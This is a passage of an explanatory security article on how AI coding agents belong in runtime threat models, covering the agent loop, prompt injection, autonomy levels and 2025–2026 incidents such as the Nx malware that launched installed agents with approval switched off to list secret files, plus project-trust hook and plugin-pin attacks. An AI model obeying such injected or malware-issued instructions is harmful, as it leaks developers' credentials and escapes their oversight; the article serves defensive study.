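# When an AI coding tool becomes part of a system's runtime threat model

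## What coding tools do on a machine, and what a threat model is

AI coding tools help people write software by passing code and requests to a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Newcastle University, dates the next step to around 2018, when TabNine and then GitHub Copilot began to suggest whole functions. Newer products, such as Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Devin, take on whole tasks. They can search a project, edit its files, run commands, install packages and submit the finished change. A tool that carries out actions like these, rather than only suggesting text, is a coding agent.

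Software companies have usually thought of the tools that build a system as separate from the system itself. A bug in a text editor inconveniences the programmer, but customers never notice it. The separation is nearly as clear for autocomplete, but much less clear for a tool that can log in to the customer database.

### One request, two tools

Programmers often ask AI coding tools to "fix this failing test". A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result.

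With an autocomplete tool, the programmer opens the faulty file, puts the cursor in the right place and perhaps types a comment about what the code should do. The tool sends the surrounding code and some snippets from other open files over the network to a model, then shows the model's continuation as dimmed text. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* explains that Tab accepts the suggestion and Escape dismisses it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature, nothing enters the file until the user explicitly accepts it. The programmer then runs the test and, if it still fails, starts again. A company may well care where its code is sent, but the programmer takes every step that changes something on the machine.

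With a coding agent, the programmer types a request and waits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which the user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent prints a one-line report and stops. The user's one request led to five actions on the machine, none of which the user chose.

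### The agent loop

The model in such a session only takes in text and puts out text, as it does in a chat window. An ordinary program, on the developer's machine or on a rented server, runs the commands. Treating this host program and the model as one thing can easily lead to mistakes about coding agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code follows the same pattern.

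The host program first gathers context into a long prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any instructions that the user or the project keeps in files, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that proposes an action but does not carry it out. It names a tool and what to do with it, for example a command and the folder to run it in.

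Next the host program checks the proposal against its permission settings, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user. It appends the result, such as file contents or error messages, to the prompt and sends everything back to the model for the next proposal. Refusals are sent back too, and Anthropic notes that after a denied tool call the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. According to Bolin, one request can take hundreds of tool calls.

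The test output goes into the same prompt as the user's own words and helps determine what the agent does next. The same is true of every file the agent opens, whoever wrote it.

An agent's closing message is a poor record of what happened. Bolin notes that an agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message", since tool calls can change the machine. A user who reads only that the bug is fixed doesn't learn what else the commands did.

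### Where files, keys and the network come in

The agent needs only two files and one command to fix the test in auth.ts, but it can reach much more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the project's files, the state of its version history, notes saved from earlier sessions, and any command the user could run in a terminal. The last item is by far the broadest, and the agent has this access because operating systems normally run a program with the rights of the account that started it. When an agent on a developer's laptop starts the tests, the tests run as that developer, and so does anything they start.

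The agent can reach keys by the same route. Developers' machines tend to hold passwords and access tokens, some in a settings file inside the project and some in a cloud provider's folder in the home directory. Unless something blocks it, the agent can open these files like any others, and Jha and colleagues include manipulating an agent into reading and disclosing such files among their threats. An agent may not even need to read a key to use it. If the developer has already signed in to a cloud account from the command line, commands the agent runs are signed in too.

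A coding tool uses the network in several ways. The host program contacts the model's provider on every pass through the loop. Commands download packages and publish code. Many developers also connect MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. These servers may connect the agent to a database or an office chat system.

A tool's authority is everything it can do with the accounts, files, keys and network access within its reach. This does not depend on what the user asked for, and for most requests it is far more than the task needs.

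Vendors do limit this access. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex starts with network access off and, on a local machine, inside a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Such limits may not cover every tool, though. Bolin says the Codex sandbox covers only the command-running tool that Codex supplies, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Two tools in one session may therefore have very different access.

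Likewise, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can restore that copy, but Anthropic says no such copy exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, and how. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, lists four questions for a team: what it is building, how that could fail or be attacked, how the team will respond, and whether the response was good enough. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence, for anything from a single piece of data to a whole environment.

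Coding agents make even the Manifesto's opening question hard to answer. A team's diagram of its payment service will show a web server, a database and a login service. It will probably leave out the laptop of the engineer who maintains them, because the laptop plays no part at runtime, when the software is running and its actions take effect. But if an agent on that laptop has a working password for the live database, the diagram is missing a component that can change the data. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan recommend that teams explicitly include coding assistants in their threat modelling, because developers hold elevated privileges and a compromised assistant can move from the local machine towards production.

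Much of the work of threat modelling consists in finding trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a place where one component relies on data or actions from another that it does not control. Jha and colleagues, whose survey draws on 142 studies, find five of them around a coding agent:

- Human and agent: the developer's request and approvals pass to the agent.
- Agent and model: the prompt goes out, and the model's output comes back.
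- Agent and tool: the agent invokes commands, compilers and other tools and relies on their results.
- Local machine and cloud: code, data or credentials move between the developer's machine and a hosted service.
- Agent and ecosystem: the agent pulls in packages and plugins from outside.

Even the small job in auth.ts crosses the first three boundaries, and the fourth if a cloud provider hosts the model. If the fix needs a new package, it also crosses the fifth. The survey warns against treating the five as separate checks, because an agent crosses several boundaries within one task, and whatever goes wrong at one tends to be accepted as trustworthy at the next. For example, a misleading sentence in a downloaded file can enter the prompt and lead the model to produce a harmful command. The damage occurs only when the host program runs that command, one boundary later.

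### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and blast radius

That misleading sentence is a case of prompt injection, in which an outsider writes text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives an example from recruitment. A company uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the company's system.

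David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Engineers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts the next piece, so it has no such separation. Filters and training lower the odds of a successful prompt injection, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

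Separation is difficult in code projects. As Jha and colleagues observe, a project's documentation properly contains instructions, such as the commands for installing it. An agent that ignored every instruction it found in a file would be little use. In the failing-test example, an outsider's text might appear in a bug report, a package's documentation, or an error message that the test prints.

Injection lets an outsider influence what the agent does. The resulting command works because the agent acts as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a story about a developer tool at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The tool was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file in which the compiler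 would put debugging notes. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the place for debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

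Hardy asks who is to blame. The code that wrote the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it "became wrong" when the company added the permission. The compiler then had authority from both its user and its owner, and had no way to mark which it was using for a given file. A coding agent is in much the same position. It has the developer's authority and reads text from many sources, and when it runs a command, the operating system identifies only the developer's account. The agent's case is worse, though. The compiler followed fixed rules, so an engineer could in principle repair it, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

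Blast radius is the most damage that one failure or takeover of a component could do. David C estimates it by supposing that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking what the worst outcome would be. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says a compromised agent has the same blast radius as a compromised developer workstation. That comparison applies to an agent that has the developer's full permissions and does not stop to ask for approval. An agent in an empty virtual machine with no keys has a far smaller blast radius, even if it uses the same model.

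### Insecure code and harmful actions

Discussions of AI coding tools often run together two risks that need different defences.

One is insecure code. A tool can write a login page that fails to check passwords properly, and there is plenty of evidence that tools write flaws like this. The studies that Jha and colleagues review include an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group and had more confidence in it. An audit of 200 applications that people had built largely by describing them to an AI found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. No attacker needs to be present when the tool writes the flaw, which does its harm later, through the released application. A reviewer, a test or a scanner therefore has time to find it before the release, though many teams evidently don't use that time.

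The other risk is harm from what the tool does while it runs. If an agent deletes a directory or sends a password to a stranger's server, reviewing its code afterward is too late to prevent the harm, and the code may well be fine. In the example with the failing test, the agent could install a package whose setup script copies the developer's keys, then deliver a correct one-line fix that a reviewer would rightly approve. Only this risk is relevant to whether a coding tool belongs in a runtime threat model.

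The same mistake can fall on either side, depending on how the tool is set up, which may be why people merge the two. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In measurements by Spracklen and colleagues, which the survey cites, the average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and the invented names often recur, so an attacker can register one and wait. If the tool only suggests the name, a developer still has to install the package and may look it up first. A tool that runs commands may install the package itself, which starts the attacker's script immediately.

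The distinction between producing code and running it is also less clear for some files. OWASP lists setup scripts, container definitions and the configuration of build pipelines, which are the automated jobs that test, package and publish software. An agent that edits one of these files has only produced code, but other programs will run that code automatically, perhaps within minutes and with wider permissions than the agent had. Review protects against such an edit only if it happens before the next automatic run.

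### Six levels of autonomy

Coding tools vary widely in how much they can do and how much of it a person sees beforehand. Jha and colleagues define six levels, based on what a tool may do without permission and what a human must approve.

| Level | What the tool does | What a person still approves | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 Autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
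| L1 Guided generation | Writes fragments on request | Whether to copy each one in | The copied fragment |
| L2 Multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes | The project, once someone accepts the edits |
| L3 Tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests, installs and external tools | Single commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, build server and connected services |
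| L4 Autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished outcome | Shared infrastructure and production |
| L5 Self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement tasks itself | The governing policies, and exceptions | Anything the policy allows |

The survey marks two of these levels as security changes. At L3 the agent starts executing actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 a person reviews only the result instead of approving each step, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear than it appears in the table, because a developer at L3 may approve only the "risky steps", after a person or some software has already decided which steps those are.

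The levels describe how a tool is used, so one product can fit several. For Claude Code, for example, Anthropic describes a Plan mode, which proposes changes without editing the source files, and a Manual mode, which asks before every edit and command. Manual mode therefore fits L3. In Auto mode, a second automated check, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user. By the survey's wording, that is close to L4, since nobody approves each step. In recent versions, Auto is also the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, so a developer can be using it without having chosen it.

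Many developers had already turned on auto-approval, which is any setting that lets an agent act without asking the user before each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. A security policy that names the product but not its settings therefore leaves out most of what matters, because "We use Claude Code" could describe an L2 arrangement or an L4 one.

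### The transition point

The transition point is the change in a tool's setup after which its failure or takeover can cause harm with no further human decision. To pass this point, a tool must both have enough authority to do harm and be able to do it without a person's decision between the fault and the harm. An agent that works unattended on a disposable machine without keys or network access meets the second condition but barely meets the first. The definition does not settle whether L3 or L4 is the better general place to draw the line.

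It refers to a change in the setup because the model and the product can stay exactly as they were, as the code of Hardy's compiler did. The change can also look harmless. Suppose the developer in our example grows tired of approving the test command and adds a rule that lets it run without approval. Anthropic itself gives a test command as an example of something a user might trust this way. As long as the developer still approves every edit, a person sees the code before it runs. Suppose the developer then lets the agent edit files freely too, which is also reasonable. A test command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent can now write those files. Together, the two permissions let the agent run nearly any code it produces, though neither seems to grant that.

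The change can also happen outside the tool's settings. When a developer signs in to the production cloud account in another window to look at a log file, they may be giving production access to the agent still working on the test.

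## Malware that used the coding tools it found installed: the Nx attack of August 2025

In August 2025, attackers ran coding agents on the machines of developers who were not using the agents at the time. The agents only had to be installed and logged in.

The attack spread through Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. According to the maintainers' account in Strumpflohner (2025), *S1ngularity*, one of the project's automated jobs checked the titles of proposed code changes in a way that let commands hidden in a title run. An attacker submitted a change with such a title and used the resulting access to obtain the token that the project used to publish on npm. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code wrote the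 faulty job. If so, insecure code written by one coding agent helped the attacker reach many other coding agents.

The attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in about two hours on the night of 26 August. npm removed them roughly four hours after the first one appeared.

### What the malware did on each machine

npm lets a package run a script as soon as someone installs it, and the malicious versions carried their malware in that script. Installing or updating Nx was enough to start it. So, in some cases, was opening a code editor. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a company where an employee opened an editor that had the Nx plugin. The plugin triggered an update, and the update ran the malware.

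Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) analyzed the script in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Most of it was ordinary code. It copied the machine's environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start, often including passwords), fetched the developer's GitHub token and read npm's settings file.

The script also looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval switched off and prompted it to search the disk and save a list of files that might be sensitive. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, then opened each listed file, bundled the contents with everything else and uploaded the bundle to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could download it. The script also added a shutdown command to the terminal's start-up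 files, so that opening a new terminal could switch the machine off. On Windows, the script exited immediately.

Developers' approval habits gave little protection, because any program running under a developer's account can start the agent and choose its settings for that session. Even if a developer approved every command by hand, which is L3 on the scale of Jha and colleagues, the malware could run the same agent at L4.

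### How often the agents did as the malware asked

Because the malware published what it stole, security companies could count the results. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* draws on data from more than a thousand of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets became public. An agent was useful to the attacker only if several conditions held, and Wiz found cases where each one failed.

| Condition | What Wiz found |
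|---|---|
| An agent on the machine | About half of victims had at least one, most often Claude Code |
| A working setup | Common failures included missing credit, login problems and a Claude Code bypass option that itself needed approval |
| A model willing to do it | Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, Gemini fewer |
| Access to the wider disk | Workspace limits stopped almost a quarter of Gemini runs |
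| A useful search | Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files |
| Stolen data | The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases |

The percentages refer to different groups, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. It is also unclear which cases the last row counts. The stolen files came from 250 cases, close to a quarter of the whole sample, so the last row may well include victims who had no agent. If so, the success rate among victims who had one would be nearer half.

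GitGuardian's (2025) separate count is easier to interpret. It found an agent on 33% of the infected systems, a smaller share than Wiz found. The malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, but only 95 (26%) produced the file list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to models that refused, although the broken logins and blocked folders that Wiz reported must account for some of them.

Even in the successful searches, Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms, among some 20,000 stolen files. The attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets overall, so the agents contributed under 5% of them. GitGuardian counted only about 1,100 secrets that still worked when it checked, and the agents' share of that lower total is still below 10%.

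McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, reran the AI step on a Mac. The attacker had changed the wording of the request several times during the night, and McCarty tried four versions on Claude and Gemini:

- One worked every time in Gemini and never in Claude.
- Another worked every time in Claude and half the time in Gemini.
- A later version never worked in Gemini and worked in two of ten tries in Claude.
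- The last worked about half the time in both.

These are a few runs on one computer, but they are evidence against treating refusals as a security control. Wiz links some refusals in the real attack to the wording that Claude followed every time in McCarty's test. McCarty concludes that the attackers limited their own attack by relying on AI to find the files.

Wiz's sample excludes machines where GitHub's command-line tool was missing or logged out, because the malware could not upload anything from them. It may still have run on those machines and saved secrets to disk. Developers who keep one command-line tool logged in are perhaps more likely to have an agent as well, in which case "about half" overstates how common agents were among everyone who ran the malware. The number of secrets also does not measure their value, and one administrator's key can do more damage than a thousand minor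 ones. The figures describe the models and agents of August 2025, which vendors have since replaced.

### Whether an agent adds anything once malware is running

Malware that runs under a developer's account can already open every file the developer can, so a sceptic will ask why it needs a coding agent and whether removing the agent would make anyone safer.

Removing the AI coding tool would have made little difference for most Nx victims, because the worst documented harm came from tokens that ordinary code had collected. In the attack's second phase, intruders used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

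The company in Google Cloud's report suffered more. The malware on the employee's machine prompted the local agent to search for files, but the intruders got in with the employee's GitHub token. They used it to extract a service account's credentials from the company's build pipeline. AWS, the company's cloud provider, trusted that pipeline to deploy software, and the intruders exploited this trust to create an administrator role for themselves. This took less than 72 hours. They then read stored files and shut down production servers and databases. Google Cloud blames the pipeline role's excessive permissions, which would have been just as dangerous if nobody at the company had installed an agent.

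Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes a larger role for the AI step, writing that the local tool helped to locate and steal GitHub and npm tokens. In the code that Gooding and colleagues examined, however, plain commands fetched both kinds of token. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

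The Nx malware had the same rights as the agent it started, so the agent was not quite a confused deputy either. In Hardy's example of a confused deputy, the compiler could write to a file that its user could not.

An agent can adapt its search to the machine it is on, whereas a fixed script looks only where its author thought to look. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, treats this as a real advance for attackers. In a small example from McCarty's test, Gemini's first search command failed because the Mac did not support some of its options, so Gemini rewrote the command and carried on. The attacker did not have to write any code for that situation. The attacker also needed no account with an AI company, because the malware used the model through the victim's login, at the victim's expense. But the many searches that never left Nx's folder suggest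 that the agent's flexibility was less useful in practice than it sounds.

Another possible advantage is that an agent's activity looks normal. Coding agents routinely read hundreds of files, so monitoring software may ignore behavior that would be suspicious in an unknown program. Security specialists call attacking a machine with the trusted tools already on it "living off the land". Google Cloud therefore advises companies to watch agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools, and to look for oddities such as an agent compiling lists of sensitive files. The Nx attacker may have gained little concealment, however, because the agents ran inside a package that Socket, the security company that published Gooding and colleagues' analysis, says its scanner flagged soon after release.

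The sceptic's argument depends on the agent and the malware having the same access, which isn't always the case. For example, a developer's agent might query a company database through an MCP server on another machine, where the database password is stored. Malware on the laptop cannot read that password, but it may be able to start the agent and have it fetch the data. A more skilled attacker might copy the agent's login for the MCP server and use it without the agent. Either way, connecting the agent lets malware on the laptop reach more, even when no one is using the agent. A team with this setup has good reason to put the agent in its threat model. On a laptop where the agent can reach only what the developer's files and logins already expose, moving the keys somewhere safer will do more good than removing the agent. Google Cloud recommends storing them in an encrypted password manager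 or the operating system's keychain instead of plain text files.

### What malware did with installed agents in 2026

The closest successor to the Nx attack came in February 2026, when two tampered versions of an editor extension for Trivy, a scanner for known software vulnerabilities, appeared on OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Plushcap's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, a summary of Socket's analysis, notes that the added code was absent from the project's public repository. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, says the malicious code in version 1.8.12 was meant to use a local coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information.

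According to Grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the code ran whenever a developer opened a project. It tried to start five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro), each with its permission checks off. HEAL Security adds that the agents ran in the background with their output hidden while the extension kept working normally. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes the second version as a refinement of the first. The instructions told the agents to gather sensitive information and publish it through a GitHub repository.

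The Trivy attack relied on the agents much more than the Nx malware did. The Nx script stole tokens whether or not it found an agent, and it used ordinary code for the upload. The Trivy code left both the search and the upload to the agents, and HEAL Security found no conventional spyware or backdoor alongside it. The attacker could easily have added ordinary theft code, but without it, those two versions could not have stolen anything from a machine that had none of the five agents.

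Another February campaign, which researchers named SANDWORM_MODE, took effect once the developer started work. Endor Labs describes npm packages that added a rogue MCP server to tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The server then used prompt injection to make the assistant read and send out login keys and cloud credentials without the developer's knowledge. An observer would see the developer's usual assistant running in a session the developer had opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* counts at least 19 packages and says that the campaign also stole keys for nine AI model providers. In July, Antipov's (2026) *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* ("An attack that looks like an AI agent's ordinary work") reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found an npm worm that could destroy files on development systems.

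ChainDrop, the biggest npm outbreak among these cases, made less use of agents. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, analysed the worm, which infected more than 400 packages in August 2026. ChainDrop's own code collected credentials, including logins for AI coding tools, from files in known locations and from the memory of running build jobs. It altered Claude Code's settings only so that the worm would run again when a session started. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) lists what appears to be the same worm among the reports of early October, with over 400 infected packages and the same method of restarting.

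Shai-Hulud, another credential-stealing worm, also relied on a fixed list. By September it was checking 469 locations, including AI tool settings (The Hacker News, *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means*, 2026). In October it turned up in a release of the Tensorlake package, where it could steal credentials and republish packages with a copy of itself inside (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). Searching a fixed list doesn't require a working AI subscription or risk a refusal from an AI model. That may be why these worms do the search themselves instead of using an agent, and it supports the sceptic's view that an agent is a poor substitute for a well-written script.

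Attackers have also used agents for something a file search cannot do. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports on npm packages that redirected an AI agent's requests to services the attackers controlled. If those are the requests a host program sends to its model, the attackers could read every file the agent put in its prompt and write the replies, which can include tool calls.

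## Code that runs when a coding agent opens a project

The Nx malware started when a developer installed or updated a package. A hostile project can start a program without an install or update, as soon as a developer opens its folder in a coding agent and confirms that they trust the folder. This can happen before the developer has typed a request or the model has done anything.

Projects can contain settings for coding agents. For example, a team that wants everyone's agent to connect to the same bug tracker might store that setting in the project, so that every copy includes it. Because of these settings, the host program asks developers whether they trust a folder when they first open it. This one-time confirmation, called project trust, lets the tool load the folder's settings and work in the folder.

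### Two tests from August 2026

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what a hostile project can do between that confirmation and the user's first prompt. The obvious route is a hook, a command that the host program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Hooks also have ordinary uses, and OpenAI's *Hooks* suggests using one to catch API keys that a developer accidentally pastes into a prompt. Developers who check a project for danger already tend to look at its hooks, so the researchers looked for other settings with the same effect and found one in Codex and one in Claude Code.

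The Codex test used a local MCP server, which is a program on the developer's machine that Codex has to start before the model can use its tools. Codex lets a project define its own local servers, including which program to start. When the user trusted the test project, Codex immediately started the researchers' program, although nobody had asked the agent to use the server.

In the Claude Code test, the project's settings changed the environment variable that lists the folders where the operating system looks for a program called by name. Claude Code calls Git, the standard tool for tracking a project's versions, when it starts up. Because of the changed list, it ran a program from the project instead of the real Git. That program could pass each request on to the real Git, and the session would then look normal.

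In both tests, the host program treated a person's single decision to trust the folder as permission to run whatever the settings named. The model had not proposed a command, so the usual permission check never took place, and even a developer who approves every command by hand would have seen no request to approve one. On a machine that holds valuable keys, trusting a folder can therefore take even a cautiously configured agent past the transition point.

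### Why a settings file can run code

The host program acts on the lines in a settings file, even though a person who opens the file sees data, usually a few names and values.

| Setting | What a reader sees | What can happen after the user trusts the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | A command beside the name of an event | The host program runs the command when the event occurs |
| Local MCP server | A tool's name and the program that provides it | The host program starts that program |
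| Environment variable | A name and a value | A program that uses the value runs different code |
| Editor task | A named build or set-up step | The code editor runs it when the folder opens |

Environment variables are the hardest of these to restrict. Some take effect only when a particular language's runtime starts, and any program can assign its own meaning to a variable. Datadog Security Labs concludes that a list of forbidden variable names will always be incomplete.

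Google's *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) addresses the same problem but covers more kinds of file. It sorts the files that agents trust into four groups: those that execute something, instruct the model, connect the agent to a service, or extend the software with add-ons. Files that instruct the model can do harm only if the model follows them, while the other three kinds can do harm however well the model behaves.

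Two settings files in the "connect" group sent Claude Code's requests to outside services instead of to Anthropic. As with the npm packages that redirected an agent's requests, whoever runs such a service could read the prompts and tamper with the replies. One of the files also turned off error reports and cost warnings. A developer may have chosen that service deliberately, since its operator takes payment in cryptocurrency and may be reselling access to the model, but the same file would also redirect the requests of someone who had not chosen it. Ordinary malware scanners often pass files like these because the settings are valid and the files contain no malicious program.

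### What Codex fixed and what stayed open

OpenAI has tightened these rules in stages. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores a project's settings, hooks and rules if the user has not trusted the project. Datadog Security Labs describes the first three fixes below, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcements, describes the last.

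| Codex version | What it closed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.122.0 | Untrusted projects can no longer load hooks or rules about which commands may run | Hooks in a trusted project still ran without a separate review |
| 0.129.0 | Codex skips each hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition | The review does not cover the script a hook calls, or MCP servers |
| 0.131.0 | Codex shows a full review screen for hooks at startup | The same gaps |
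| 0.169.0 (November 2026) | Automated runs keep project settings and MCP servers off in untrusted folders, even when the user has allowed Codex to edit files there | Projects the user has trusted |

The 0.129.0 change is the most interesting because it accounts for projects that change after someone has trusted them. When a user approves a hook, Codex stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from the hook's text. If a later update adds or edits a hook, its hash won't match a stored one, and Codex asks for approval again. OpenAI applies the same rule to hooks in plugins, so installing a plugin does not approve its hooks.

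But the fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. If the hook runs a script stored in the project, someone can change the script without changing the definition, and Codex will run the new script without asking. MCP servers had no second review, which is why the August test worked. Codex would ask before running a program as a hook but would start the same program without asking if the project listed it as an MCP server.

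*Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026) lists another fix in version 0.147.0, this one concerning symbolic links (files that point to other files). Claude Code had no equivalent of the hook review when Datadog Security Labs ran its tests.

### Fake interviews and malicious packages

Attackers were exploiting project settings in code editors before they turned to agents. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download a project and trust it in Visual Studio Code, which then ran a task stored in the project. The request is hard to refuse because a candidate who won't open the project may lose the interview.

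Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a similar file in a folder named "coding-challenge". Someone submitted it on 19 March to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, and no security engine flagged it for several days. The file was meant to download code from the internet and run it in memory when a developer opened the folder in an editor. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and the downloaded code resembled campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea.

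By May 2026, attackers were also targeting Claude Code's hooks. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) records three malicious npm packages from one account, and SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* counts five, which two accounts published within an hour. The packages imitated well-known libraries, and some included the real library's code. Each also contained a Linux program that stole credentials and a settings file that registered it as a Claude Code start-up hook. npm ran the program once during installation, and the hook was meant to run it again every time the developer started a session in the affected project. OSV later tied the packages to IronWorm, a campaign that uses stolen GitHub and npm logins to publish more infected packages.

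The hook gave the attackers persistence. It added nothing on the first run, since the program already had the developer's permissions during installation. SafeDep warns that the hook can remain after the package is deleted if its settings file stays behind, so the developer may still have the malware.

The hook may have worked less often than this suggests. npm puts each package in its own subfolder, while Claude Code reads the settings of the project it opens, and neither account explains how the file would get from the package's folder to the project's settings. SafeDep mention only that someone might copy it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes relatives of the Shai-Hulud worm that do this step themselves, writing hooks into Claude Code's settings and tasks into Visual Studio Code's.

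### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

Developers also add hooks and MCP servers by installing plugins, which can bundle several of these components. Red Hat (2026) points out that one part of a plugin can call a second, which calls a third, and that users who "consented to an install" never agreed to these parts individually.

Plugin marketplaces try to make that single consent safer by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. The marketplace records that version's commit hash, a unique 40-character identifier, and agents are supposed to install only that version, whatever the plugin's owner does later.

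*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that four major agents did not enforce the pin. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version from Git but did not check which version they received. Git lets a project's owner give a branch, or line of development, a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and if the two clash, Git silently uses the branch (Constantin, 2026). The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code and still report the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different form of the flaw, with the same result.

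AIR call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does nothing. Trent explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the machine. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account and a repository that changed hands as ways this could happen. AIR's earlier research, which reported 925 skills (a related kind of add-on) hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected, suggests that this is realistic. AIR sell a plugin marketplace that they say was not vulnerable, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

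The vendors responded in different ways:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June, but its release notes did not mention the fix.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its changelog. AIR confirmed on 12 August that the fix worked.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by late September, though GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change.
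- Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the product.

As of 18 September, the flaw had no entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install the Claude Code update quickly.

The fix is small. After downloading a plugin, the agent compares the code it received with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR argue that marketplaces cannot make this check, because the agent looks up the version on the user's machine. A marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that forbid hash-like branch names, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents officially support, and it would not help Gemini CLI users.

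### The dispute over folder trust

Anthropic and OpenAI treated Plugin4Shell as a fault to fix, but Anthropic did not take the same view of code that runs after a user trusts a folder.

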